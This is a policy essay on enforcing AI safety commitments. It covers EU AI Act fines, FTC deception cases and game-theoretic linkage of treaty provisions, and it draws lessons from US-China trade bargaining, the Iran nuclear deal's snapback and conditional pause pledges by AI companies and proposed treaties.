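The EU AI Act sets fines for breaching particular duties. For most companies, the maximum fine is a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

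| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million | 7% |
| Most duties for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million | 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million | 3% |

A general-purpose model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission would have to show that the provider had intentionally or negligently broken a relevant duty, but not that it had broken any others. When setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

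The same maximum applies if a provider refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate, withholds requested information, or ignores an order to correct a problem. This is useful for enabling provisions because a company with a dangerous model might prefer to refuse an evaluation if the fine for refusing were small. Under the Act, the Commission can punish the refusal severely without first proving what the evaluation would have found.

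These powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. No fines under them appear to have been made public yet, and providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So it is too early to know how heavily the Commission will punish a company that breaks one duty but meets the rest.

### Could one broken pledge be deception?

The White House Accord is voluntary and has no fines of its own, but a company that signs it and makes false claims about its conduct may violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in American commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looks for a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

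One misleading claim can be enough, even if everything else the company says is true. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to save them. The FTC has also applied the rule to AI products. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 to settle charges that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

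Suppose a company that signed the Accord monitors its models and has a working board committee, but tells customers that an outside auditor has approved its controls when no auditor has. That claim is a false statement about the present, and business customers who handle sensitive data might well choose a supplier because of it. The FTC would therefore have a plausible case based on that claim alone.

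The FTC would find it harder to bring a case if the company promised to hire an auditor by 31 December but did not hire one until March. A missed deadline does not by itself prove that the promise was deceptive. The case would be stronger if the company had never intended to keep the promise, or had kept advertising it after abandoning the plan. A company that said only that it would "aim" to meet a date would have an even easier defence. Some pledges, such as those on preventing the theft of model weights, may also have little influence on what ordinary customers buy.

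A company can also avoid future claims of deception by openly withdrawing a pledge. The FTC can act when a company's conduct doesn't match its statements, but Section 5 does not require the company to make ambitious promises. After a successful case, cautious lawyers might advise their clients to promise less.

No public FTC decision appears to have treated a broken pledge on frontier AI safety as deception. The penalty for a first offence might also be modest. The FTC usually can't impose civil fines for an initial violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from using one important method of recovering consumers' money in court. But the FTC can order a company to stop making false claims, and it can seek fines if the company violates the order, which often lasts 20 years.

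## Does tying provisions together make them easier to enforce?

No regulator can fine A or B, so if A is tempted to break the compute cap, it has to weigh what B would stop doing in response. If B would suspend only its own compliance with the cap, A risks losing only the cap's benefits. If the provisions are linked, B might also stop sharing its test results, so A has more to lose from a breach. But once A has decided to break one provision, it also has less reason to keep the rest.

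### How an easy provision can support a hard one

Economists first worked out this argument for companies. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked whether two firms that compete in several markets can keep prices high more easily than firms that meet in only one. Either firm could gain for a while by undercutting the other, but a price war would follow and both would earn less. In some markets the firms have so much to lose that neither is close to undercutting the other. They can threaten a price war there to deter undercutting in a market where the temptation is stronger.

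Three numbers describe the same choice for A and B:

- c is what a state gains each year from a provision when both sides comply;
- d is the one-time gain from cheating while the other side still complies;
- δ (delta) is the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.8, a gain of 10 next year is worth 8 now.

Suppose that cheating on a provision ends it for good. A state that cheats loses c next year, which is worth δc now, then c in the following year, worth δ²c, and so on. These losses add up to c × δ/(1 − δ). A provision enforced alone therefore holds if

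c × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ d

If the parties link several provisions, a breach of one ends them all, so a state that plans to cheat on one may as well cheat on all of them in the same year. Linked provisions hold if the sum of their c's and the sum of their d's meet the same condition.

With δ at 0.8, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 4. The gains below are invented.

| Provisions | c | Loss from cheating (4c) | Gain from cheating (d) | Result |
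|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation exchange | 3 | 12 | 4 | Holds |
| Compute cap | 2 | 8 | 12 | Fails |
| Deployment limit | 1 | 4 | 10 | Fails |
| Evaluation and cap | 5 | 20 | 16 | Holds |
| Evaluation and deployment | 4 | 16 | 14 | Holds |
| Cap and deployment | 3 | 12 | 22 | Fails |
| All three | 6 | 24 | 26 | Fails |

The evaluation exchange has 8 to spare. The cap is 4 short and the deployment limit 6 short, so the exchange can support either of them but not both. If all three are linked, a state that broke them all at once would come out 2 ahead, so even the evaluation exchange, which would have held alone, is lost. Breaking only the cap, or the cap and the deployment limit together, would still leave a state worse off, because it would lose 24 either way. With these numbers, A and B should link the evaluations to the cap, which is worth 5 a year to each, and accept that they can't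 enforce the deployment limit.

The results are sensitive to δ. If it rises to 0.82, the multiplier is about 4.6 and the full package holds. If it falls to 0.75, the multiplier is 3 and neither pair holds. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI within two years might care little about what happens after that, and linkage would then do little to restrain it.

### What the example leaves out

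The condition assumes that B notices every breach within a year. B would certainly notice if A stopped sending test results, but it might miss a secret training run. Linking the evaluations and the cap raises the penalty for such a run, but it doesn't help inspectors find hidden chips. With the link, A risks losing 20 to gain 12, so B needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching the run to deter A. If the chance is only 20 percent, A's expected loss is 4, which is less than the gain, and the threat fails.

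It also assumes that the gains stay the same and that neither side expects the agreement to have a final year. Suppose larger models become more valuable, and the gain from breaking the cap rises from 12 to 17. The evaluations and the cap then fail as a pair, by 20 to 21, although the evaluation exchange is as useful as before. The numbers may also differ between the two states, and the condition has to hold for each.

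B also has to be willing to carry out its threat. After discovering a secret run in A, B would need A's test results more than ever, so ending the exchange then would hurt B. If A expects B to back down, the link won't deter A.

Finally, the example adds up the benefits as if the provisions were independent. But the deployment limit relies on the test results, so it would soon fail if the exchange ended, even if no one had linked them. Spagnolo, who applied the theory to international policy around 2000, found that linkage helps more when a government sees two kinds of cooperation as substitutes, because losing both at once hurts more than the sum of losing each alone. When each provision makes the other more valuable, losing one already removes much of the other's benefit, so threatening to end the second adds less.

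### When linkage adds nothing

Linking provisions brings no benefit if each one already holds on its own, and it may put them at risk. It also doesn't help if none of them holds on its own, as with the cap and the deployment limit.

Similar provisions can't support each other either. If two provisions had the same numbers as the cap, a side that broke both would gain 24 and lose 16, the same ratio as for the cap alone. This matches a central result in Bernheim and Whinston, that identical firms with constant costs gain no power to collude by meeting in several identical markets. An agreement needs at least one provision that both sides value highly and have little temptation to break.

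Using that provision to support another also has a drawback. In the example, each provision either holds or fails, but A and B could also have deepened the evaluation exchange, perhaps by sharing more sensitive results that each would be more tempted to withhold. They can't use the exchange's spare 8 for this if they use it to support the cap. Limão (2005) found the same trade-off in *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies*, a theoretical study of agreements that link trade to problems such as pollution. When governments value the two issues independently, linkage increases cooperation on one at the expense of the other. It can increase both if progress on one issue makes governments more willing to act on the other. It is hard to say in advance which case an AI agreement would fit.

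### Acting on a false alarm

Inspectors can also report a breach that never happened. Suppose each of the three provisions produces a false alarm in 5 percent of years, independently of the others. At least one false alarm would then occur in about 14 percent of years (1 − 0.95³) and about 54 percent of five-year periods (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

If a false alarm ends only the provision it concerns, A and B lose on average 5 percent of the agreement's remaining value each year. Under full linkage they lose 14 percent, and the whole agreement is more likely than not to end by mistake within five years.

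False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a state has less reason to protect an agreement that will probably end anyway. The linked evaluations and cap held earlier by 20 to 16. With two chances of a false alarm, the pair survives an honest year with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. The state's weight on next year falls from 0.8 to about 0.72, and the multiplier from 4 to about 2.6. A state that cheats then loses 13 and gains 16, so the pair fails. The evaluation exchange alone would still hold, by 9.5 to 4. For the pair to hold again, A and B would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 2.4 percent for each provision.

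B can't solve this by ignoring alarms. Green and Porter (1984) studied cartels whose members can't see one another's prices and have to guess from market conditions whether somebody is cheating. They showed that such a cartel must sometimes start a price war when demand falls, even though nobody has cheated, because members could otherwise cheat without being punished.

Linkage can reduce errors if B considers the alarms together. Matsushima (2001) showed that firms that compete in many markets can judge each other more accurately, since a firm that cheats everywhere produces far more bad signals than chance would. If B ended the agreement only after two alarms in one year, false alarms would trigger this in about 0.7 percent of years. But A could then break one provision without risking the others, so B would still need a smaller response to a single alarm. The alarms also may not be independent.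 If one faulty sensor network can set off all three, false alarms will tend to occur in the same years. Linking the provisions then adds less to the harm from errors, but B also learns less from several alarms at once.

### Graduated responses

In a graduated system, the response grows with the evidence and the seriousness of the breach. After a first alarm, B would ask for an explanation and a visit. If A didn't cooperate, B would withhold comparable benefits within the same provision. Only a confirmed serious breach, or a series of smaller ones, would affect the linked provisions. B would also have to stay within the law on breach and countermeasures.

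Suppose the visit clears up four out of five false alarms, reducing each provision's rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. With three provisions, a false alarm then gets past the inquiry in 3 percent of years and 14 percent of five-year periods. The multiplier for the evaluations and the cap recovers to about 3.6, and the pair holds again, by 18 to 16.

The inquiry has to be quick because 100,000 H100s can reach the cap in 29 days. The last step also has to be severe. If B suspended the pair for only three years, a mistake would be easier to repair, but a cheat would gain 16 and lose less than 10, even with perfect monitoring.

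The World Trade Organization has rules of this kind. A government that wins a dispute and still can't get the other side to comply should first try to retaliate in the same sector. It may then turn to other sectors under the same agreement, and to a different agreement only if the earlier options are impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough. The retaliation must also match the harm. In a dispute over bananas, arbitrators allowed Ecuador in 2000 to suspend obligations to the European Communities worth up to $201.6 million a year, partly by withdrawing protection for intellectual property. Ecuador never did so, and the parties settled in 2001. The threat may have helped, but the United States was already retaliating in the same dispute, so the case doesn't show how much.

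### Evidence from alliances, trade and airlines

Maggi's survey *Issue Linkage* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of linkage. In enforcement linkage, a state punishes a breach in one area by withdrawing cooperation in another. In negotiation linkage, states bargain over several issues together. In participation linkage, members press outsiders to join, for instance by refusing to sell them chips. The best-known statistical studies in political science concern negotiation, so they are more informative about whether A and B would sign than about whether they would comply.

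In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945. He included talks that failed, because a study of treaties alone can't show what makes agreement more likely. He matched negotiations in which one side offered a trade deal with similar negotiations without such an offer, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of an alliance. But matching can't rule out that governments offered trade deals where they already expected to succeed.

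Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Both were more likely to open their farm markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. The link gave manufacturers who wanted better access abroad a reason to press their own government for concessions on farming. It worked better when an institution made it credible. An AI agreement could similarly give companies a reason to support inspections if, for example, chip makers could sell to a country only while it admitted inspectors.

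There is some evidence on compliance too. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, compared 177 states between 1972 and 2002. Trade agreements that made their benefits depend on respect for human rights were often associated with less repression. Agreements that only mentioned human rights were not consistently associated with less repression, and neither were ordinary human rights treaties. The difference is striking, though governments that already planned to improve may have been more willing to accept the strict terms.

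In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) studied buffer states, which are small countries between rival powers. Those whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those whose alliances did not. There are few such states, though, and partners that trade may have more reason to defend each other even without a treaty.

The closest test of Bernheim and Whinston's argument comes from airlines. Evans and Kessides (1994) studied the 1,000 largest US domestic routes from 1984 to 1988 and found higher fares where the competing airlines also met on many other routes. This fits the idea that each airline avoided cutting fares for fear of retaliation on other routes. But a secret training run is hard to detect and can't be reversed, whereas airlines can see one another's fares every day and easily reverse a price cut.

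### Chips for rare earths

The United States and China have recently imposed restrictions in response to each other's. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. According to consultancy figures reported in *Mercuria commits $500 million to US strategic minerals reserve initiative* (Sinha, 2026), China controls up to 70 percent of rare-earth mining, 85 percent of refining capacity and about 90 percent of alloy and magnet production. American companies design the most advanced AI chips.

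In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. In Geneva the next month, the two governments agreed to a 90-day pause and to cut tariffs by 115 percentage points each. The White House's *ART OF THE DEAL* (2025) announced the agreement as the end of retaliation. Within weeks, Washington complained that rare earths were arriving too slowly and stopped sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in July after further talks. The same month, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the bargain over rare earths.

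The pattern repeated in the autumn. The United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff. At the end of October, he and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year.

That truce has survived even though some promises were only partly kept. The two sides kept it going at their May 2026 summit without announcing new tariffs or export controls (Heritage Foundation, 2026), and later extended it by two months from 10 November. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that by then China was on track to meet its 2026 soybean promise but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Under strict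 full linkage, any of these shortfalls would have ended the truce. The United States instead kept complaining and bargaining, perhaps because a collapse would have hurt its own manufacturers.

New restrictions still prompt threats of retaliation. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month, which gave China another way to apply pressure.

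### An AI dialogue announced beside trade measures

The two governments announced their AI dialogue in September 2026 after a summit in Washington. They had discussed AI alongside their economic and trade consultations a few days earlier, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows. The American fact sheet then listed these items, among others:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November;
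- a channel for communicating about AI incidents;
- Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028;
- better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction;
- a Board of Investment to discuss obstacles to investment;
- further talks on shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals.

Business Today's *US China trade deal* (2026) covers the trade items, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes China's version, an eight-point consensus that also lists AI alongside tariffs.

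Neither government's published passage on AI makes the dialogue or the channel depend on any trade measure. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are almost the same apart from the name of the technology. Press accounts of the trade items don't report that they depend on the AI provisions either. Under the announcement, the United States would have no stated right to withdraw the tariff cuts if China never used the channel, or to close the channel if China bought no coal.

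The items may still be linked politically. Either government could have demanded the channel in return for agreeing to something else, and negotiators don't always publish such bargains. But an unwritten link deters less, because each side has to guess what it would lose by breaching the agreement. It may also encourage retaliation that the other side didn't expect.

### The reporting that a channel needs

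It is also unclear what would count as a breach of the channel. The American fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By mid-November, public statements still hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

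Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules at home that oblige its big AI developers to disclose serious incidents. The two sides would then have to settle how grave an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that severely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

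These steps depend on one another, because a government can't pass on information about an incident that its companies have concealed. Existing rules cover part of the need. A California law that took effect in January 2026 normally gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but they report to a state office. Fifteen days would also be far too slow if an agent were still active inside a foreign hospital's network. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI system could behave dangerously in a laboratory without causing such an incident.

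Linking the channel to trade would do little about this, because a larger penalty for hiding an incident has little effect when nobody can detect that it was hidden. If China sent no alerts for a year, the United States might not be able to tell whether China had hidden an incident or had none to report.

### What November produced

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a modest first step towards the evaluation provision between A and B, although nobody proposed that either side test the other's models.

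Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention the incident channel, chips or rare earths. When reporters asked Trump what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

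The most specific result was the spoken understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions made with AI. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect this understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the clearest public statement about how an AI commitment relates to the rest of the relationship, and in it Bessent treats the commitment as separable.

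The talks could still have been worthwhile despite their modest results. Before the meeting, experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be a realistic success. But neither government appears to have published what its officials exchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether the meeting achieved even that.

### Should the channel depend on trade?

An emergency channel is most useful when relations are bad, but that is also when linking it to trade would be most likely to close it. China has shut down safety talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate and other subjects. In July 2024, it suspended talks on arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States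 and China would do better to state that the incident channel stays open whatever happens to tariffs. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

A compute cap, by contrast, may need support from another provision, because the temptation to break it is strong. The United States could offer to sell China chips for as long as it kept to the cap. But China might not value the offer much. Bessent says it has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it may buy under licence, while it tries to develop its own. Also, if China broke the cap, the United States could stop further sales but couldn't recall the chips it had already delivered, which China could use for a forbidden training run.

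Rare earths would give China a somewhat better way to enforce the cap, since American factories need regular deliveries and China could stop them if the United States broke it. But American stockpiles would weaken that threat over time. Sinha reports that in September 2026 the commodities trader Mercuria committed $500 million to Project Vault, an American programme to build such stockpiles.

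## How can obligations be made conditional on one another?

A conditional obligation is a duty that starts, continues or ends only if a stated event occurs. For example, the United States might agree to sell China chips for as long as China keeps to a compute cap. Conditions let a government promise things it would not promise outright. But somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, which gives the parties something new to dispute.

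### Five kinds of condition

| Kind | Example | Who decides whether it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The cap binds A and B once both have ratified it | Usually a depositary, the official who keeps the documents and counts the ratifications |
| Matching | A admits evaluators to its laboratories if B does | A judges B, and B judges A |
| Sequence | B lifts its ban on chip exports after A has declared its large data centres | Often an inspector, who reports that A has finished |
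| Suspension | B may stop sharing test results while A withholds its own | The complaining party, a council or a court |
| Exit | The cap ends after five years, or A may leave if its supreme interests are at risk | The calendar, an expert body or the departing state |

Entry conditions usually cause the least trouble because anyone can count ratifications, although some require judgement. For example, the benefit of signing an EU code depends on officials finding the code adequate. Suspension causes more trouble, because if the agreement doesn't cover it, the parties fall back on the general treaty rules about material breach, which invite dispute.

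A and B can avoid many disputes by choosing an event that is easy to observe, but such an event may have little to do with what they care about. For example, it will be clear to both when five years have passed, but B may still not know whether the world has become safe enough to lift the cap.

### Why parties split an exchange into steps

Suppose A has to act first, perhaps by opening its data centres to B's inspectors. If B takes what it learns and does nothing in return, A loses 12 units and B gains 12. B would also lose A's future cooperation, which is worth 5 units to B. Cheating therefore leaves B 7 units better off, so A won't go first.

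A and B can divide the exchange into steps. A opens some of its sites, B opens some of its own, and they repeat this until both have finished. At each step, B can gain only the value of that step by cheating, but it would still lose 5.

| Steps | Gain from cheating at one step | Loss from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 | 12 | 5 | Fails |
| Two of 6 | 6 | 5 | Fails |
| Three of 4 | 4 | 5 | Holds |

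More steps would make each one safer, but they take time. If inspectors need two months to confirm each step, three steps take six months and twelve take two years. Some things also can't be divided into steps. A can reveal its data centres a few at a time, but B knows how a valuable algorithm works as soon as A reveals it.

The example assumes that B still has 5 to lose after the third step. If the relationship ends with the exchange, B can accept A's last 4 units, give nothing back and lose nothing. A can foresee this, so it will withhold the third step. The second step then becomes the last one, and A has the same reason to withhold it. By this reasoning, the exchange never starts.

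The best remedy is for something valuable, such as regular access to chips, to continue after the last step. If this continuing benefit is worth only 3 to B, the last step has to be smaller than the others, and the agreement would hold with steps of 4.5, 4.5 and 3. A and B could also leave the end date open, or ask a third party to hold what each side owes and release both at once.

Scher and colleagues mention several mechanisms that would give each side continuing leverage over the other. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several governments. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if their owner left the agreement. The MIRI draft adopts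 none of these. Each would penalise a government for leaving, but the government would have to accept that its rival could shut down part of its economy, perhaps by mistake.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States is the best practical test of these ideas. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreed text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), gave each limit its own figure and duration. Most of the limits concerned the enrichment of uranium, which is done in machines called centrifuges. Uranium enriched to low levels can be used as reactor fuel, and uranium enriched to about 90 percent can be used in weapons.

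| Provision | Limit | Planned length | When Iran exceeded or renounced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years | July 2019 |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years | July 2019 |
| Research on advanced centrifuges | Four types, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years | September 2019 |
| Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment | 15 years | November 2019 |
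| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 | 10 years | January 2020 |
| Extra monitoring | Several measures | Up to 25 years | February 2021 |

Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA reported regularly on these commitments, so the other governments could see which ones Iran was keeping and how far it exceeded the limits set by the rest.

The sanctions were to end when the IAEA reported that Iran had completed a list of nuclear measures, which it did in January 2016. This meant neither government had to take the other's word on whether Iran had complied. Iran still had to do the physical work before it received the main relief. It filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, which was hard to undo, but it put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and could reinstall them later.

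President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had been confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. He objected to the deal itself, including the dates on which its limits would expire, and did not base the withdrawal on any of the deal's conditions for stopping. American sanctions returned within six months, and many European companies left Iran to avoid them.

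Iran had few ways to respond. The deal's strongest penalty, the return of UN sanctions, would have fallen on Iran itself. But a participant with an unresolved complaint could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and Iran had stated in the text that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds for doing so.

Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal and then chose to stop meeting its commitments "in part". From May 2019 it announced five reductions in compliance, about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse them if it received the economic benefits it had been promised. The "in part" wording did some good. Iran kept the extra monitoring in place until February 2021, almost three years after the withdrawal, and each side could still imagine returning to the full deal.

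It also let Iran go far beyond the deal's limits without taking any single step that the Europeans thought worth ending the deal over. Iran enriched uranium to 4.5 percent in July 2019, to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Britain, France and Germany began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the matter to the Security Council. In October 2023 they and the EU made a partial response by keeping some sanctions they were due to lift.

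### The snapback of September 2025

The Europeans had held back a much harsher response, known as snapback, which quickly restores suspended penalties when one party alleges a breach. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* let any participant state trigger snapback by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, six earlier resolutions would apply again in full.

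This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally block new sanctions on Iran, but here a veto could only block the continuation of relief. The drawback was that the mechanism restored all the UN sanctions at once. The Council could decide to restore only some of them, but any permanent member could veto that decision. The Europeans therefore had no sure way to answer a small breach, such as a stockpile of 301 kg, with only a small part of the sanctions.

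The resolution also did not settle who could use the clause. It listed the United States among the participants and had no rule for a participant that left. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, citing that list, and nearly all the other Council members refused to recognise the attempt.

By the summer of 2025 Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The three countries were not satisfied with Iran's response. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

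An exit condition largely explains the timing. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and snapback would end with it. Because the process took 30 days, the Europeans had to start by mid-September or lose their last major threat. This was the problem of the last step, with a fixed deadline. Once they carried out the threat, Iran had no UN sanctions relief left to protect.

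Monitoring did not recover. In July 2026 the IAEA said it could no longer fully monitor Iran's programme, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Snapback can't be the only cause, since Iran had cut its cooperation with inspectors after the bombing, before the sanctions returned.

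Governments still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to trigger them. Iran insisted in a letter of 2 December 2026, covered in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, that the resolution and everything under it expired on 18 October 2025. The resolution's text makes this an all-or-nothing question too. All the old sanctions continue indefinitely if the snapback was valid, because it then cancelled the expiry date along with the relief, and none remain if it was invalid.

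The drafters had removed the veto from only one decision. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel of experts that supports the sanctions committee, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The United States now wants to set up a panel outside the UN.

A and B could try to combine the speed of snapback with a graduated response by agreeing on a schedule of penalties in advance. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster in A, they would stay at that site and B would delay its next shipment of chips. If they confirmed a run above the cap, all shipments would stop. Nobody would have to choose the penalty during a crisis. But A could consult the schedule and decide that some breaches were worth committing despite the penalty.

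### Pauses that depend on competitors

AI companies have made conditional promises too. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause.

The change responds to a real problem, because a company that stops while others continue may lose its influence and prevent very little. But when several companies make pausing conditional on having a significant lead over all the others, at most one of them can meet the condition. Suppose two companies are a month apart, and both believe that their next models are dangerous. Neither has much of a lead, so neither pauses, although a pause by both might help most in such a close race. Outsiders would also find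 the condition hard to check, since a company can judge its lead only by guessing what its rivals have not released.

A matching condition avoids the first difficulty. If each company promises to pause when the other does, both can meet the condition by pausing at the same time. But both can also keep going forever without breaking the promise, because neither has paused. They therefore need a date on which both will pause and a way to check that both have.

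Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it.

The order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators on its own without giving up much, while coordination requires other companies. In terms of the example, Anthropic took a step that it could bear to lose. The evaluators might also supply the evidence that a later agreement on pace would need, since a company could hardly rely on a rival's word that it had slowed down.

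OpenAI's pledge is encouraging, but for two companies, agreeing to admit evaluators is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down. Matching also concerns how a practice starts, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI would do if Anthropic later restricted its evaluators' access. OpenAI has since presented its agreements with four outside evaluators as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, so it is hard to tell how much its conduct depends on Anthropic's.

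### A pause that depends on the model

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, makes a pause depend on the danger of the model. It has two triggers:

1. If a model exceeds a compute threshold, its developer must submit to audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. Evaluators from national AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, test the model at intervals during development.
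2. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development is paused.

The institutes set the compute threshold and can revise it. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

This design could attract governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. A may expect the institutes to find an unacceptable risk within a year, while B may expect them never to find one. Both can sign because each believes the treaty will end up requiring what it already thinks reasonable. The design also removes the excuse that a competitor hasn't stopped, since A must pause a dangerous model whatever B does.

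The difficult judgment then falls to the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it does. Evaluators will often be unsure. An unclear result should hold the model back under the first wording, but development continues under the second. Because tests are still immature, the choice of wording could matter more than the level of the compute threshold.

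The institutes may also disagree with each other. According to the paper, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. A's institute would then decide whether A's companies had to stop. If A's institute were stricter than B's, A would fall behind, and A's government would notice. The proposal doesn't explain how the institutes would settle such a disagreement. A and B could require a joint finding to resume development after a pause, but B could then prolong a pause on A's best model by refusing to agree.

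### The stages in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route from today's politics to their full agreement, in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare principles for AI, renounce being the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before very large training runs.
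3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that it must solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence.
6. It puts the solutions into practice.

The route sensibly begins with stages that require little of either side and give each evidence about the other. But it doesn't specify what has to happen before the parties move from one stage to the next, or who decides. Either government could therefore stay at the second stage for years and claim to be making progress.

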